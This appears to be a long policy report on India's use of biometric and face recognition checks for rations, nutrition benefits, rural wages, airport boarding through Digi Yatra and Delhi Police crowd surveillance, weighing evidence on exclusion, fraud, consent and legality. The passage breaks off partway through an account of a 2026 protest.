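On 28 September 2017, Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl, died in Jharkhand's Simdega district. Her mother said she had died asking for rice. The family had received no rations for months because officials had cancelled its ration card for not being linked to Aadhaar. Food-rights campaigners said she had starved to death, and an opinion article in DailyO argued that the biometric system was depriving people of their right to food. The state government said she had died of malaria.

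The evidence that the family lost its ration is stronger than the evidence about what killed the girl. The two explanations for her death are compatible, since undernourished children are more likely to die of infections. Her case began with the cancelled ration card rather than a failed fingerprint check, so the family would have received nothing even if the scanner had worked.

Ruplal Marandi died in Deoghar district that October. His family said the ration shop had turned them away because their fingerprints did not match, which makes his case a closer example of a failed check. Officials again denied that hunger caused his death.

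In *Aadhaar Failures*, Khera (2019) describes practical difficulties people across India had in getting welfare and argues that they reflect problems inherent in the project. Individual cases cannot show how many deaths Aadhaar contributed to, because campaigners went looking for such cases and poor families also went hungry before Aadhaar. But an average loss of 10 percent can include a family that loses everything for months, and these cases suggest how much that can matter to people with no savings.

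### When a failed check leads to a cancelled card

Households can still lose a ration card over verification. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (September 2026) reported that the government would give affected households three months to reactivate their cards through e-KYC.

Removing unused ration cards could make room for poor families who are still waiting, because the government caps the number of people who can qualify and some cardholders have probably died, moved or stopped wanting the grain. But if officials treat a card as inactive because nobody has collected grain with it, they may also remove households that tried to collect their ration and kept failing the biometric check. Those households would then have to pass another identity check to get back on the list. If that took the full three months, a family of five would miss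 75 kilograms of grain, unless the state made up the arrears. The social justice ministry's October 2026 rules on alternative documents do not help these households, because the food ministry runs the ration system.

On 1 October 2026 Patrika reported that UIDAI had launched face authentication for rations, with the stated aim of preventing irregularities. This may help people with worn fingerprints, but a face check through UIDAI still needs a linked number, a charged device and a network connection.

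## How did face recognition become a condition for food rations and wages?

UIDAI introduced face authentication to help people with worn fingerprints. Two ministries have since made it the normal way to claim a benefit. The Ministry of Women and Child Development uses it for food given to pregnant women, new mothers and small children, and the Ministry of Rural Development uses it for wages villagers earn on public works.

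### From optional to compulsory in seven months

India has about 1.4 million anganwadis, government-run village centres that provide childcare, meals and take-home rations. Their workers used to keep 11 paper registers. In March 2021 the ministry began replacing these with a phone app, the Poshan Tracker, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). Workers used the app, a tool for monitoring the centres, to record opening times, attendance and children's growth.

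The ministry tested face recognition in the app in August 2024, in five states and the city of Chandigarh. That December it extended the feature nationwide "on an optional basis", New Kerala reports. On 30 May 2025 it ordered that the check be compulsory, according to The News Minute's *Facial recognition on Poshan app*. From 1 July, workers had to match a woman's face before giving her a take-home ration, and from 1 August they had to do so before registering anyone new, according to Eastern Mirror (2025). Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women's nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* notes that the ministry also changed the app to enforce the order.

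The check works as follows:

1. The worker enters the woman's Aadhaar details, and a one-time password goes to the phone number on her Aadhaar record.
2. The worker photographs her face, and the app compares the picture with her Aadhaar photograph.
3. At each distribution, usually twice a month, the worker photographs her again, and the app compares the new picture with the one it has stored.
4. If the faces match, the worker hands over the food.

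The ministry told Parliament that a woman goes through the first two steps only once. An old Aadhaar photograph should therefore cause trouble only at the start, but many women get stuck there. The later checks can also be sensitive to small differences in appearance. In BOOM's *When a face scan decides who eats and who keeps their job*, a worker asks a woman to cover her head with a scarf because she wore one in the stored picture.

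The ministry has not said what software compares the faces. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that a researcher examined the app and found ML Kit, a free Google tool that locates faces in pictures. Google replied that ML Kit cannot recognise individuals. Another program must therefore do the matching, and the finding does not support the article's conclusion that a Google algorithm decides who gets food. The ministry has also not disclosed whether anyone tested the system's accuracy on pregnant women.

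### What the coverage figures leave out

Government figures cited by Rizwan show that 47.3 million people were eligible at the end of 2025 and 45.1 million had completed the Aadhaar step. Only 27.9 million, or 59 percent of those eligible, had received rations through face recognition. The article gives 52.7 percent, which does not match its own counts. Rizwan probably overstates the problem by treating everyone else as excluded, since some centres had no food to distribute and some workers fed people who had not passed the check.

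By June 2026 the ministry reported that 97.87 percent of 43.7 million active beneficiaries had completed the Aadhaar step and a face match, and 932,322 had not. Coverage ranged from 99.94 percent in Karnataka to 74.99 percent in Arunachal Pradesh. Two members of Parliament had asked how many people received their food late or not at all because of failed checks. South First reports that the ministry did not provide those figures and cited the matching rate instead.

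The matching rate also rises when workers delete people who fail. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors demanded "100% FRS completion" (FRS is the face recognition system) and often told them to remove three or four women per centre who kept failing, then enrol others who could pass. The number of people on the list fell by 3.6 million between the two counts. Some of this may be due to children growing too old for the programme and the removal of real duplicates, and the fall is too small to account for most of the rise in coverage. But the figure of 932,322 leaves out women deleted for failing the check, so it probably understates the problem.

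### Who pays for a failed match

Renu (Rizwan changed her name), a 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand, no longer looked like her Aadhaar photograph, taken when she was 18. Her one-time password went to a phone that her husband had taken to a building site in Delhi. Ten weeks after she gave birth, her rations had stopped and her name was off the list. Preeti, an anaemic woman in Bihar, went without rations for four months of her pregnancy. She twice travelled four kilometres to update her photograph, and both times staff told her the server was down. She expected her face to change again after the birth. A gynaecologist told Rizwan that pregnancy can change skin colour and weight, and that these changes tend to be greater where malnutrition is common.

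A mother's failed match can also affect her children, because the app uses a parent's identity for a child without an Aadhaar number. One worker was told to remove at least four children after their mothers' checks failed, but she kept feeding them with what food she had.

Workers also spend money and time on the face checks. One who earns Rs 10,500 a month spends nearly Rs 1,000 of it taking women to an office 12 kilometres away, where the phone signal is better. Another spends more than four hours a day on the checks in the weeks when they are due. The ministry says it gives workers smartphones and money for data. Workers told Rizwan that the phones had stopped working years ago, and that a data allowance of Rs 2,000 a year does not cover plans costing about Rs 300 a month.

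At some centres in Jharkhand, workers still called women in for face checks when no food had arrived for two months. The programme's rules do not require this, but the workers said that the system drops people who stay away too long. Since there was no food to steal, the checks served only to keep the women's names on the list.

### What the protests changed

In December 2025 nearly 10,000 anganwadi workers protested in Karnataka, and one of their demands was an end to face recognition. Ten of them met ministry officials in Delhi. On 11 February 2026 an app update let pregnant and nursing women register with a voter card, passport, bank passbook or ration card if a supervisor approved the document. The update helps women whose Aadhaar phone number is out of date, but Rizwan reports that it did not remove the face check.

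The ministry offers other exceptions. The app can match faces without an internet connection, and a woman who cannot reach the centre can nominate someone to collect her ration. There is also a helpline, although Preeti and other excluded women had never heard of it. None of these clearly covers a woman who reaches the centre but whose face does not match.

### How much fraud was there?

The ministry says it aims to remove duplicate beneficiaries and "ghosts", people who exist only on paper, and to make sure that food reaches the registered person. According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, the programme had no system for authenticating beneficiaries before the Poshan Tracker. Fraud was therefore a plausible risk, since a worker could invent a name and sell the food.

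The ministry has published no count of the false claims it has stopped. Reetika Khera told Rizwan that nobody has rigorous evidence of how much food people steal from the programme. One face check at registration would expose most invented names. Repeating the check twice a month makes it harder to record a delivery to a real woman who never came, but it cannot prevent someone from handing over less food than is recorded. Fingerprint checks in ration shops could not prevent this either.

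The ministry does not appear to have published an impact assessment either. The known details of the pilot come from the ministry's reply to a formal request for information. It reported phones with too little memory, passwords that did not arrive and slow scans, and said it had then improved the app.

### The rural jobs scheme: from photographs to faces

The evidence of fraud is much stronger in the rural jobs scheme. Auditors had found officials billing for days that nobody worked, and the Andhra Pradesh trial showed that biometric payment could reduce such fraud.

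In 2021 the rural development ministry introduced an attendance app, the National Mobile Monitoring System. A supervisor photographs the workers twice a day, and the app tags each picture with its location. The ministry made the app compulsory in 2022, according to IAS Score's *Manipulation in MGNREGS Digital Attendance System* (2025), and universal from 1 January 2023. By August 2025 supervisors were recording 95 percent of attendance through it, the ministry told Parliament.

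Wages changed in a similar way in January 2024, when the ministry made Aadhaar-based payment the standard method. This method uses a worker's Aadhaar number as the address for a bank transfer. Workers don't scan anything on payday, but a mistake in linking the number to their scheme record or bank account can delay their wages.

The photographs were easy to fake. In July 2025 the ministry reported that supervisors were uploading unrelated pictures or photographing old photographs instead of the workers. In some pictures, the number of workers or the mix of men and women did not match the attendance list. The app was supposed to make attendance records trustworthy, but four years after its launch the ministry responded to these problems by ordering manual checks. According to the exam-preparation site SuperKalam, village officials had to verify every record, and officials at three higher levels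 had to check samples of 20, 10 and 5 percent.

This finding is also the best argument for face matching, because a face match with a liveness check can show that a particular worker was present, rather than only that some people were, as a group photograph does.

### What the new law requires

Parliament replaced the jobs scheme in December 2025. The new law took effect on 1 July 2026 and raised the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of work a year. India Code's *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025) requires an authorised person to record attendance daily "using biometric attendance systems". It also requires biometric authentication of workers, officials and transactions in whatever manner the central government specifies.

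The attendance and authentication clauses do not mention faces. The government itself chose face recognition in the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), where it also promised exceptions for poor networks, faulty devices and other "genuine cases".

The Act also allows for workers without Aadhaar, since job cards must list Aadhaar numbers only "if any". In August 2026 the Ministry of Rural Development used section 7 to limit this flexibility. Its *Related to Aadhaar authentication for the VB G RAM G* (2026) applies the usual section 7 conditions to workers, including the duty to enrol. If a face, fingerprint or iris check fails, officials should offer another biometric or a one-time password where feasible. If neither is possible, they can scan the signed QR code on the worker's Aadhaar letter or card.

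These fallbacks are more detailed than those in the nutrition programme, and the QR code doesn't require a readable face or the worker's own phone. However, they do not help someone who refuses to have an Aadhaar number. At a worksite, they also have to work the same day, because if a match fails in the morning and nobody records the worker another way, the official record shows an absence.

The Act entitles everyone who has done the work to be paid, but a worker who is missing from the record has to file a complaint to prove they did it. Compensation for late wages would be of little help, because it is 0.05 percent a day, or 75 paise on Rs 1,500, and workers get none for days that nobody recorded.

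Under the Act, officials may cancel a new job card only if it is a duplicate, the whole household has moved away permanently, or all the household's adults have died. Failing or refusing a face check is not a ground for cancellation. In its answers, the government says that old cards remain valid until replaced for workers who have completed e-KYC, but it does not explain what happens to workers who have not.

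### Objections from both directions

In June 2026, a coalition of workers' groups complained that face attendance excludes people who turn up for work (Nitnaware, *Rural workers' groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout*). The following month, people from tribal communities in Andhra Pradesh marched against the app because of poor phone signals (Aruna, 2026, *Tribal Stage Padayatra Against Face App for VB-G Ram G*). The research group LibTech India warned that "even well-meaning officials may be pushed to digitally exclude workers" to improve their statistics (The Siasat Daily, *No new anti-graft measures in VB-G RAM G*). Anganwadi workers describe the same pressure.

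There is evidence that people still fake attendance. In October 2026, an opposition leader circulated a media report about a cloned version of the official app that used stored photographs to mark mass attendance, according to The New Indian Express' *Attacking poor's rights while invoking Lord Ram* (2026). The leader's party also alleged forgery in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh, according to Hindustan Times' *UP Congress chief slams BJP over VB G RAM G 'attendance fraud'* (2026). These are partisan claims, but the next month Amar Ujala reported that one district in the state was moving to dismiss 24 people over irregular attendance.

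The rural development minister launched a more secure version of the app on 23 October, which Jagran says is meant to stop fake attendance. It may well block recycled photographs, but it cannot stop a supervisor and a real worker from agreeing to record a day's attendance and share the wages. Other checks in the Act are better suited to that kind of fraud. Technical staff must measure the completed work before anyone is paid, attendance lists are open to the public, and each village must audit its projects at least every six months.

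As with the nutrition programme, the ministry does not seem to have published an impact assessment or an estimate of how many workers lose pay because of failed matches.

### Is compulsory face matching lawful?

The government's main legal argument relies on section 7 of the Aadhaar Act. The Act counts a photograph as biometric information, so a face check can be a form of Aadhaar authentication. For the jobs scheme, the government can also cite the 2025 Act, in which Parliament itself required biometric attendance.

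SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, objects that people who need food cannot freely consent to a face scan. This is true, but section 7 of the Aadhaar Act does not depend on consent, and the Supreme Court's majority upheld it in 2018. SFLC.in also attributes to the Supreme Court a passage that calls mandatory authentication without an alternative a violation of privacy, but the majority cannot have held this. Data protection law does not help much either, because it has an exemption for state benefits, which a later section examines.

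The group's second objection is that officials have introduced most welfare face recognition through circulars, although a limit on privacy needs a clear basis in law. This objection is stronger against the nutrition programme than against the jobs scheme. Under the Aadhaar Act, authentication means checking a person's details against UIDAI's central database. The first face match in the Poshan Tracker arguably meets that definition. The twice-monthly check against a picture stored in the app does not seem to meet it, particularly when the phone is offline. The ministry could argue that the repeat check only applies the result of the first, but section 7 does not clearly provide for this.

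Even if a law authorises face matching, it must pass the proportionality test, and necessity is probably the government's weakest point. PM-Kisan, a programme that pays farmers Rs 6,000 a year, lets them verify their identity with a one-time password, a face scan or another biometric, according to SFLC.in. The government would have to explain why a pregnant woman collecting food needs a stricter check than a farmer collecting cash. It could answer that passwords often fail to arrive, which is why Himachal Pradesh gave ration shops face authentication in 2025. That is a good reason to offer face matching as an option, but not to refuse other methods.

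Children have the strongest claim against exclusion. The 2018 majority protected children's benefits, and removing a child from a meals list because the app did not recognise the mother is hard to reconcile with that protection. However, the judges were not considering face recognition, and SFLC.in notes that courts have yet to rule on its use in welfare.

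## Is Digi Yatra optional in practice?

Digi Yatra, the face recognition system at Indian airports, has always been officially voluntary. Passengers can show a guard an ID card and a ticket instead, whereas a woman who cannot pass the face check in the nutrition programme may lose her food. The Ministry of Civil Aviation announced Digi Yatra in 2018 and launched it on 1 December 2022. Since then, passengers have complained that staff enrolled them without asking, or that they could not find a lane without a face scan.

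### From the phone to the gate

At Indian airports, officers of the Central Industrial Security Force (CISF), a federal police force, check tickets and identity documents at the terminal door. They and airline staff check passengers again further in. Digi Yatra replaces most of these checks with cameras:

1. The passenger installs an app, enters contact details, proves their identity with Aadhaar or another approved document, and takes a selfie.
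2. The app stores an encrypted credential on the phone. This is a digitally signed record that ties the passenger's face to their identity.
3. Before the flight, the passenger shares the credential and travel details with the departure airport.
4. At the terminal entrance, security and the boarding gate, software compares the passenger's face with the one they shared.
5. The airport deletes the face data 24 hours after the flight leaves.

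This design has a privacy advantage over Aadhaar's central database. In the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Digi Yatra FRT Data* (2024), the minister told Parliament that the foundation running the system stores no personal information about users, so a breach there should expose no collection of faces. But airports hold face data temporarily. Passengers used Digi Yatra about 740,000 times at Delhi in November 2025, or roughly 25,000 times a day, so Delhi airport probably holds at least 25,000 people's face data at any moment.

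The 24-hour limit is also less firm than it sounds. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022), a discussion paper from the government's policy think tank, pointed out that the limit applied to face data in the airport's own database. The policy set no clear deletion times for other information or for copies held elsewhere. It also let operators change the deletion settings "based on security requirements on a need basis" and share passenger data with any security or government agency under whatever protocols applied. The minister told Parliament that data was shared with the departure airport for a limited time. These clauses allow much more than that, though they do not prove that any agency has received passengers' face data.

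### Who runs it

The Digi Yatra Foundation is a non-profit company set up in February 2019. The state-owned Airports Authority of India holds 26 percent of its shares, and the companies that run the Bengaluru, Delhi, Hyderabad, Mumbai and Cochin airports hold the other 74 percent.

In 2023 the news site MediaNama asked the Ministry of Civil Aviation for information about Digi Yatra under the Right to Information Act, India's freedom of information law. The ministry replied that the Digi Yatra Foundation might have the information but that the Act did not cover the foundation, according to The Wire's *Digi Yatra Not Under RTI as Run by a Private Non-Profit Body*. The ministry later told Parliament that the Act does not cover the foundation because it is a non-profit company (Ministry of Civil Aviation, 2024).

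That reason is incomplete, because the Act can cover a company that the government owns, controls or substantially finances. The ministry can reasonably argue that the government neither owns nor substantially finances the foundation, since the Airports Authority is a minority shareholder and airport operators pay for the system. Critics can answer that the ministry controls the foundation, because it wrote the policy the foundation carries out. Until someone settles whether the Act applies, outsiders have no legal right to demand the foundation's contracts, error rates or complaint records. Panoptic, a project that tracks face recognition in India, instead asked the ministry for the tenders and any legal opinion on the foundation's creation in its *RTI to Ministry of Civil Aviation on DigiYatra Foundation*.

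### Enrolment at the terminal door

On Christmas Eve 2023, Tavish Pattanayak was queuing at Delhi airport when security staff checked passengers' documents and told them to look at a screen for a photograph. Biometric Update's *Air travellers allegedly having biometrics enrolled in Digi Yatra without consent*, which summarises a report in The Hindu, says both security personnel and private staff were enrolling people this way. Bhati (2024), in *Govt pushes people to register for Digi Yatra, collects facial data*, reports that many passengers had similar complaints. In The Free Press Journal's *Brazen theft of privacy*, a passenger at Hyderabad says staff took photographs without explanation and one of them asked, "what is your problem?"

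These accounts do not fit the official design, in which passengers enrol themselves on their own phones. If staff enrolled someone from a photograph taken at the door, the credential may never have been on that person's phone, and the ministry's main privacy assurance would not be true of their data.

SFLC.in (2024) wrote to the ministry and the aviation regulator that July. It said that passengers who declined had trouble finding other gates, and it objected to staff telling people that the law required them to register. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, advises passengers to ask for the consent message and insist on selecting "No". This is sound advice, but passengers who follow it may have to argue with a security officer when they have a flight to catch.

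### What the Delhi survey measured

The best-known figures come from LocalCircles' *29% fliers surveyed who signed up for DigiYatra at Delhi airport say* (2024), a survey by an online community platform. It asked people who had flown from Delhi in the previous six months how they had signed up, and 10,892 replied:

| Answer | Share of everyone who replied | Share of those who had signed up |
|---|---|---|
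| Signed up without knowing it was a Digi Yatra queue | 29% | 49% |
| Signed up because there was no regular queue | 15% | 25% |
| Signed up knowingly for the benefits | 15% | 25% |
| Had not signed up | 41% | – |

The right-hand column is calculated from the other figures. Of everyone who replied, 44 percent had signed up unwillingly, which is about three quarters of those who had signed up. LocalCircles understated this finding by reporting the 44 percent as a share of those who had signed up.

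The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* describes the sample as 21,000 passengers, which is probably double the true number. LocalCircles reports "over 21,000 responses", which is roughly the total number of answers to its two questions.

The survey is weak evidence of how common the problem was. Only registered members of the platform could take part, 62 percent of respondents were men, and LocalCircles ran the survey after receiving complaints, which may have attracted people who were already annoyed. The wording also biased the results in both directions. Respondents could not say that they had signed up knowingly for a reason other than the benefits. Those who had not signed up could only say that they "always found the regular queue", so the survey missed people who refused and then had to hunt for one. Still, more than 3,000 people said they had signed up by mistake at a single airport, which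 is too many to attribute to a few careless guards.

### Why lanes matter

LocalCircles also reported that Delhi airport had reserved most of its entry gates for Digi Yatra. This can slow down passengers who don't use it, even if no guard pressures them to.

In a hypothetical terminal, 1,000 passengers arrive each hour at ten lanes, and the guard at each lane can check 120 people an hour. With 100 people per lane, no lasting queue forms. If 300 of them join Digi Yatra and the airport gives them six lanes, each of those lanes gets 50 people. The other 700 passengers share four lanes, or 175 each, which is 55 more than a guard can check. After an hour, a person joining the back of a conventional queue waits about 27 minutes. If the airport had reserved three lanes instead of six, every lane would still get 100 people.

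Some of the time that Digi Yatra users save can come from longer waits for passengers who decline to use it. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Implementation of Digi Yatra Programme* (2025) says the system saves passengers about half their time at checkpoints. Two MPs had asked for the findings of any recent assessment, but the ministry gave no method, no waiting times in minutes and no figure for the conventional lanes.

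The monthly figures in the same answer show that usage depends heavily on the airport. Delhi's count fell by 22 percent between January and February 2024, just after the complaints became news, while Bengaluru's rose by 9 percent. Delhi staff may have stopped enrolling people without asking, although February is a shorter month and by July the count was higher than in January. At Varanasi, use fell from about 118,000 in March 2025 to 24,000 in May. Passengers' views on privacy do not change that quickly, so the airport probably changed how it ran its entrances or how it counted.

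The growth in use is also evidence that many people like the system. App downloads rose from 3.8 million at the end of 2023 to 19 million by November 2025. Someone who downloads an app at home chooses more deliberately than someone photographed at an airport door. Frequent flyers also benefit a lot from not having to take out an ID card at every checkpoint.

### How the ministry responded

In January 2024, the minister at the time, Jyotiraditya Scindia, responded to a letter from the opposition MP Saket Gokhale by saying that airports could enrol people only if they agreed, according to Scroll.in's *Passengers can only be registered on Digi Yatra upon their consent*. The India Forum reports that Scindia and the foundation's chief executive both acknowledged the lack of consent and said that staff would be trained.

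That July, Gokhale asked in Parliament whether the ministry had received complaints of forced enrolment and what it had done about them. The reply, the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Enrollment of Passengers for DigiYatra* (2024), did not say whether the ministry had received any. It mentioned "some media reports", said that publicity and signs at airports told people the system was voluntary, and added that the ministry had "sensitised" airport operators to the reports. The ministry gave almost the same answer when other MPs asked how it looked after passengers unwilling to use Digi Yatra.

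Signs and training are useful, particularly for people who join the wrong queue by accident. But NITI Aayog had already warned in 2022 that being aware of face processing is not the same as consenting to it. A sign cannot replace asking passengers for consent at the camera. The ministry's July answer did not mention any penalty for staff who fail to ask, or any minimum number of conventional lanes.

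### What became of NITI Aayog's advice

NITI Aayog chose Digi Yatra as its test case for using face recognition responsibly, but it had already been involved in the project. In 2021 the Digi Yatra Foundation asked it to help find a start-up to build the system, and NITI Aayog ran the competition. Its paper was still critical in places. It concluded that if the government made Digi Yatra mandatory "in any way", the system would have to pass the Supreme Court's privacy test. Digi Yatra might fail the first step, which requires a law, because it is based on a ministry policy and a regulator's guidelines.

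An April 2024 edition, Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), carries a disclaimer that NITI Aayog, which paid for the study, takes no responsibility for its findings. It went further than the 2022 paper on compulsion, stating that "at no time should FRT [face recognition technology] become mandatory", but was milder on other points. The 2022 paper had said that a new data protection law must also protect people from state agencies, including the police. The 2024 edition replaced that passage with a sentence noting that the IT ministry was working on a framework.

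| Recommendation | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|
| Keep manual checks in the long run | Airports still offer them, as the original policy promised |
| Explain data collection in English and a local language | The ministry reports signs and publicity, but passengers report enrolment without explanation |
| Get consent from each adult, not from the head of the family | Still a recommendation in 2024 |
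| Set deletion times for each type of data and define security exceptions | Still a recommendation in 2024 |
| Write rules for sharing data with other agencies | Still a recommendation in 2024 |
| Set up an ethics committee | Still "proposed" in 2024 |
| Create a complaints process with appeals, and allow non-government audits | Still a recommendation in 2024 |

The 2024 edition relied on a 2021 version of the policy and said that Digi Yatra operated at three airports, although the ministry's figures show passengers using it at 13 in January 2024. The foundation may therefore have adopted some of the advice in ways that the study does not record. But the ministry's answers to Parliament in July and August 2024 and December 2025 do not mention an ethics committee, an appeals process or rules for sharing data with security agencies.

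### International flights

By November 2026 Digi Yatra had more than 26.5 million users and had handled over 110 million journeys at 39 airports, up from 24 a year earlier. That month the ministry began trials for international departures at Delhi, Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Cochin, Mumbai, Chennai and Amritsar. The trials run until the end of December and cover Indian citizens with e-passports on selected Air India and IndiGo flights, according to *Centre starts DigiYatra trial runs for international flyers in seven cities* (Lalitha, 2026).

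These passengers need a new credential. To create it, they scan the printed code in the passport, hold the passport against a phone that can read its chip, take a selfie and confirm their details. Where the equipment exists, they can then use face checks at the terminal entrance, security and boarding gate. Hindustan Times' *Government to test Digi Yatra at major airports for international departures* (2026) adds that existing immigration procedures stay in place.

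The ministry plans a wider international rollout in 2027 that takes passengers' feedback into account, and will add 25 domestic airports that year. If it collects feedback only from people who used the face gates, it won't learn how long everyone else waited.

### Has Digi Yatra crept?

Digi Yatra's purpose has barely changed. The cameras still check passengers on their way to a flight, and extending them to international departures applies the same check to more people. However, the policy lets passengers agree to share data with taxi companies and other businesses. That would be a new purpose for a face scan, so NITI Aayog wanted the app to leave this option off by default.

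An additional airport uses the data in much the same way as the first. A security agency searching passengers' faces for a suspect would be a different kind of user, and the policy allows for that. The public would struggle to find out if it happened, because the ministry treats the Digi Yatra Foundation as outside the Right to Information Act.

The strongest evidence of creep concerns compulsion, but the complaints describe two separate problems. Passengers whom staff photographed without asking did not consent, even if they could have refused without consequence. Others knew they were joining Digi Yatra but could not find a regular queue, so they had no easy way to avoid it. For them, Digi Yatra was close to a de facto requirement at Delhi in the winter of 2023–24, although a passenger who insisted could still fly without it. Whether it is still close to a requirement depends on waiting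 times in the Digi Yatra and regular lanes, which the ministry has not published.

Pressure to cut back the conventional lanes is likely to grow. The 2024 study lists lower staffing needs among Digi Yatra's benefits, but an airport can save on staff only by having fewer people check documents by hand. As more passengers enrol, each conventional lane will serve fewer people and seem more wasteful to the company paying for it. The policy provides for a manual check, but a single slow lane at the far end of the terminal would satisfy it.

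## How did a tool for finding missing children come to be used at protests?

Digi Yatra passengers can ask for a manual check, but people who walk past a police camera have no such choice, because a one-to-many search works without their cooperation. Delhi Police acquired their facial recognition system in 2018 to trace missing children. In July 2026 they used it on crowds at a student protest and said it had identified 2,873 people with police records.

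### A court order about missing children

In *Sadhan Haldar v. NCT of Delhi*, a case about missing children, the Delhi High Court directed the city's police to get face recognition software. Police would use it to compare photographs of children reported missing with those of children in care homes. The Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify ‘habitual protesters’* dates the purchase to March 2018.

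Software suited the task because care homes house tens of thousands of children, more faces than any officer can remember, and some of the children are too young to name their village. In a trial that April, the software searched photographs of about 45,000 children in homes, and the Ministry of Women and Child Development reported 2,930 matches in four days.

In August 2018 the police told the High Court that the software was 2 percent accurate. A year later the ministry put the figure below 1 percent and said the software could not tell boys from girls. These figures are hard to reconcile with the April trial, unless many of its matches were wrong or officials were measuring different things.

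Children's faces change quickly, which makes them hard for any face recognition system to match. The software failed with children but might still work on adults. Its failure was a good reason to test it on adults before relying on it, but the police do not appear to have published any such test.

### From parades to protests

The police first used the software on crowds at national-day parades, three times according to The Free Press Journal. On 22 December 2019 they used it at a political rally for the first time, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke in Delhi. Protests against a new law that gave non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries a faster route to citizenship were spreading at the time. Police also began running footage of the protests through the software to pick out "habitual protesters" and "rowdy elements", according to The Star's *Police use face recognition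 software as India protests intensify* (2019), which cites The Indian Express.

According to Eastern Eye's *Use of facial recognition in Delhi rally sparks privacy fears*, a police spokesman said the force had acted on "credible intelligence inputs about possible disruptions" and did not use race or religion to build its datasets. Protecting a prime minister at a public rally is a legitimate aim, and searching for a few people who have made threats could serve it. Searching for people who protest often is much harder to justify, because protesting is legal.

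The databases show how far the purpose had moved. The News Minute's *Explained* recounts that The Indian Express found three in 2019:

- More than 150,000 "history-sheeters", people whom the police keep on file as repeat offenders.
- About 2,000 terrorism suspects.
- A set of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", compiled from images of earlier protests.

Rajan Bhagat, a senior officer at the Delhi Police crime records office, told reporters, "We don't have any protesters' data", according to The News' *India’s use of facial recognition tech during protests causes stir*. His statement is hard to reconcile with the third database. If the Indian Express account is right, a person who attended one protest could be among those whose faces police searched for at the next.

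The High Court's direction had covered missing children, and no law had extended it to protesters. In 2025 the home ministry told Parliament that the system operates under an order the Delhi Police themselves issued on 9 June 2022, which allows its use to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". When they issued the order, the police had already been searching protest footage for two and a half years. The News Minute reports that, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation, the force carried out no privacy assessment before introducing the technology.

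### Arrests after the 2020 riots

In February 2020, riots in north-east Delhi killed 53 people, most of them Muslims. Police had a great deal of video and many frightened witnesses, so face recognition had an obvious use. Searching footage of an arson attack for the people who set the fire is also more limited than scanning everyone at a rally.

The police searched many more photographs than those in criminal records. The home minister, Amit Shah, told Parliament in March 2020 that the software had identified more than 1,900 people, using voter card and driving licence data but not Aadhaar. A year later the police commissioner said that police had identified 137 of the people arrested by matching them with criminal records, and 94 from driving licence photographs and other information. The police had therefore searched photographs that people had provided to get a driving licence, without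 telling them.

A face recognition match is most dangerous when nobody looks for other evidence. The News Minute says an investigation by The Wire and the Pulitzer Center found that police had identified some of the accused by face recognition alone. The Wire's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* describes a man it calls Ali, whom police arrested in March 2020 in a case that involved the technology. He says officers beat him, and he spent more than four and a half years in jail before a court granted him bail. A trial that might have tested the match had still not finished by then, though the grant of bail does not show that the match was wrong.

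Police went on to use the software after violence at the Red Fort in January 2021 and in the Jahangirpuri neighbourhood in April 2022. Asked in an information request whether it had led to arrests, they declined to answer, saying that doing so could impede investigations.

### What an 80 percent match means

In 2022 Delhi Police disclosed that they treat a match of 80 percent or more as positive. This figure is almost certainly a similarity score, which is not the chance of having the right person. Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary on an exam-coaching site, calls it an accuracy rate.

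The police have not published how often this software scores two strangers above 80 when the images are as blurred or angled as those from police cameras. That figure is needed to judge how reliable an 80 percent match is.

A match below the 80 percent threshold may still give an investigator a name. The Internet Freedom Foundation, which obtained the police reply, reported that officers classify such matches as false positives that need corroborating evidence.

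### Searching a crowd against a large database

Even a very low false match rate can produce many wrong names when police search a whole crowd. Consider a hypothetical protest with these assumptions:

- Cameras scan 10,000 people, of whom 100 really are in the police database.
- The database holds 350,000 records, one per person. The News Minute gives this as the highest of three published sizes for Delhi's database, the others being 20,000 and 300,000.
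- The software recognises 90 of the 100 people who are in the database.
- The chance that a stranger's face wrongly matches any single record is 1 in 10 million, and the errors are independent.

The software compares each stranger with 350,000 records, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^350,000, or about 3.4 percent. It therefore wrongly flags about 340 of 9,900 strangers. It also flags 90 people correctly, so only about one flag in five is right.

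| Chance of a false match per comparison | Strangers wrongly flagged | People rightly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | About 2,920 | 90 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 million | About 340 | 90 | 21% |
| 1 in 100 million | About 35 | 90 | 72% |

The last row is somewhat optimistic, because a threshold strict enough to achieve it would probably miss more of the 100.

If 1,000 people in the crowd were in the database, and the software recognised 900 of them, about three quarters of the flags would be right at a false match rate of 1 in 10 million. The police would also make fewer mistakes if they searched only for 2,000 terrorism suspects, rather than everyone with a police file. They would then wrongly flag about two people instead of 340.

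### Jantar Mantar, 2026

In May 2026 the authorities voided the results of the national medical entrance exam after the paper leaked. About 2.2 million students had competed for roughly 130,000 places. Many of them joined protests led by the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), which began as an online joke after the chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. The protesters held a 36-day sit-in at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest site, and on 20 July a march towards Parliament ended in violence.

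BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* describes a police van called Ikshana, which had eight cameras on a telescopic mast and ran live face recognition on the crowd. Police also placed four face recognition units at the main entrances and exits. According to police sources in Mehrotra's *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (2026), the units searched only for wanted people, absconders and known offenders, and did not use Aadhaar records.

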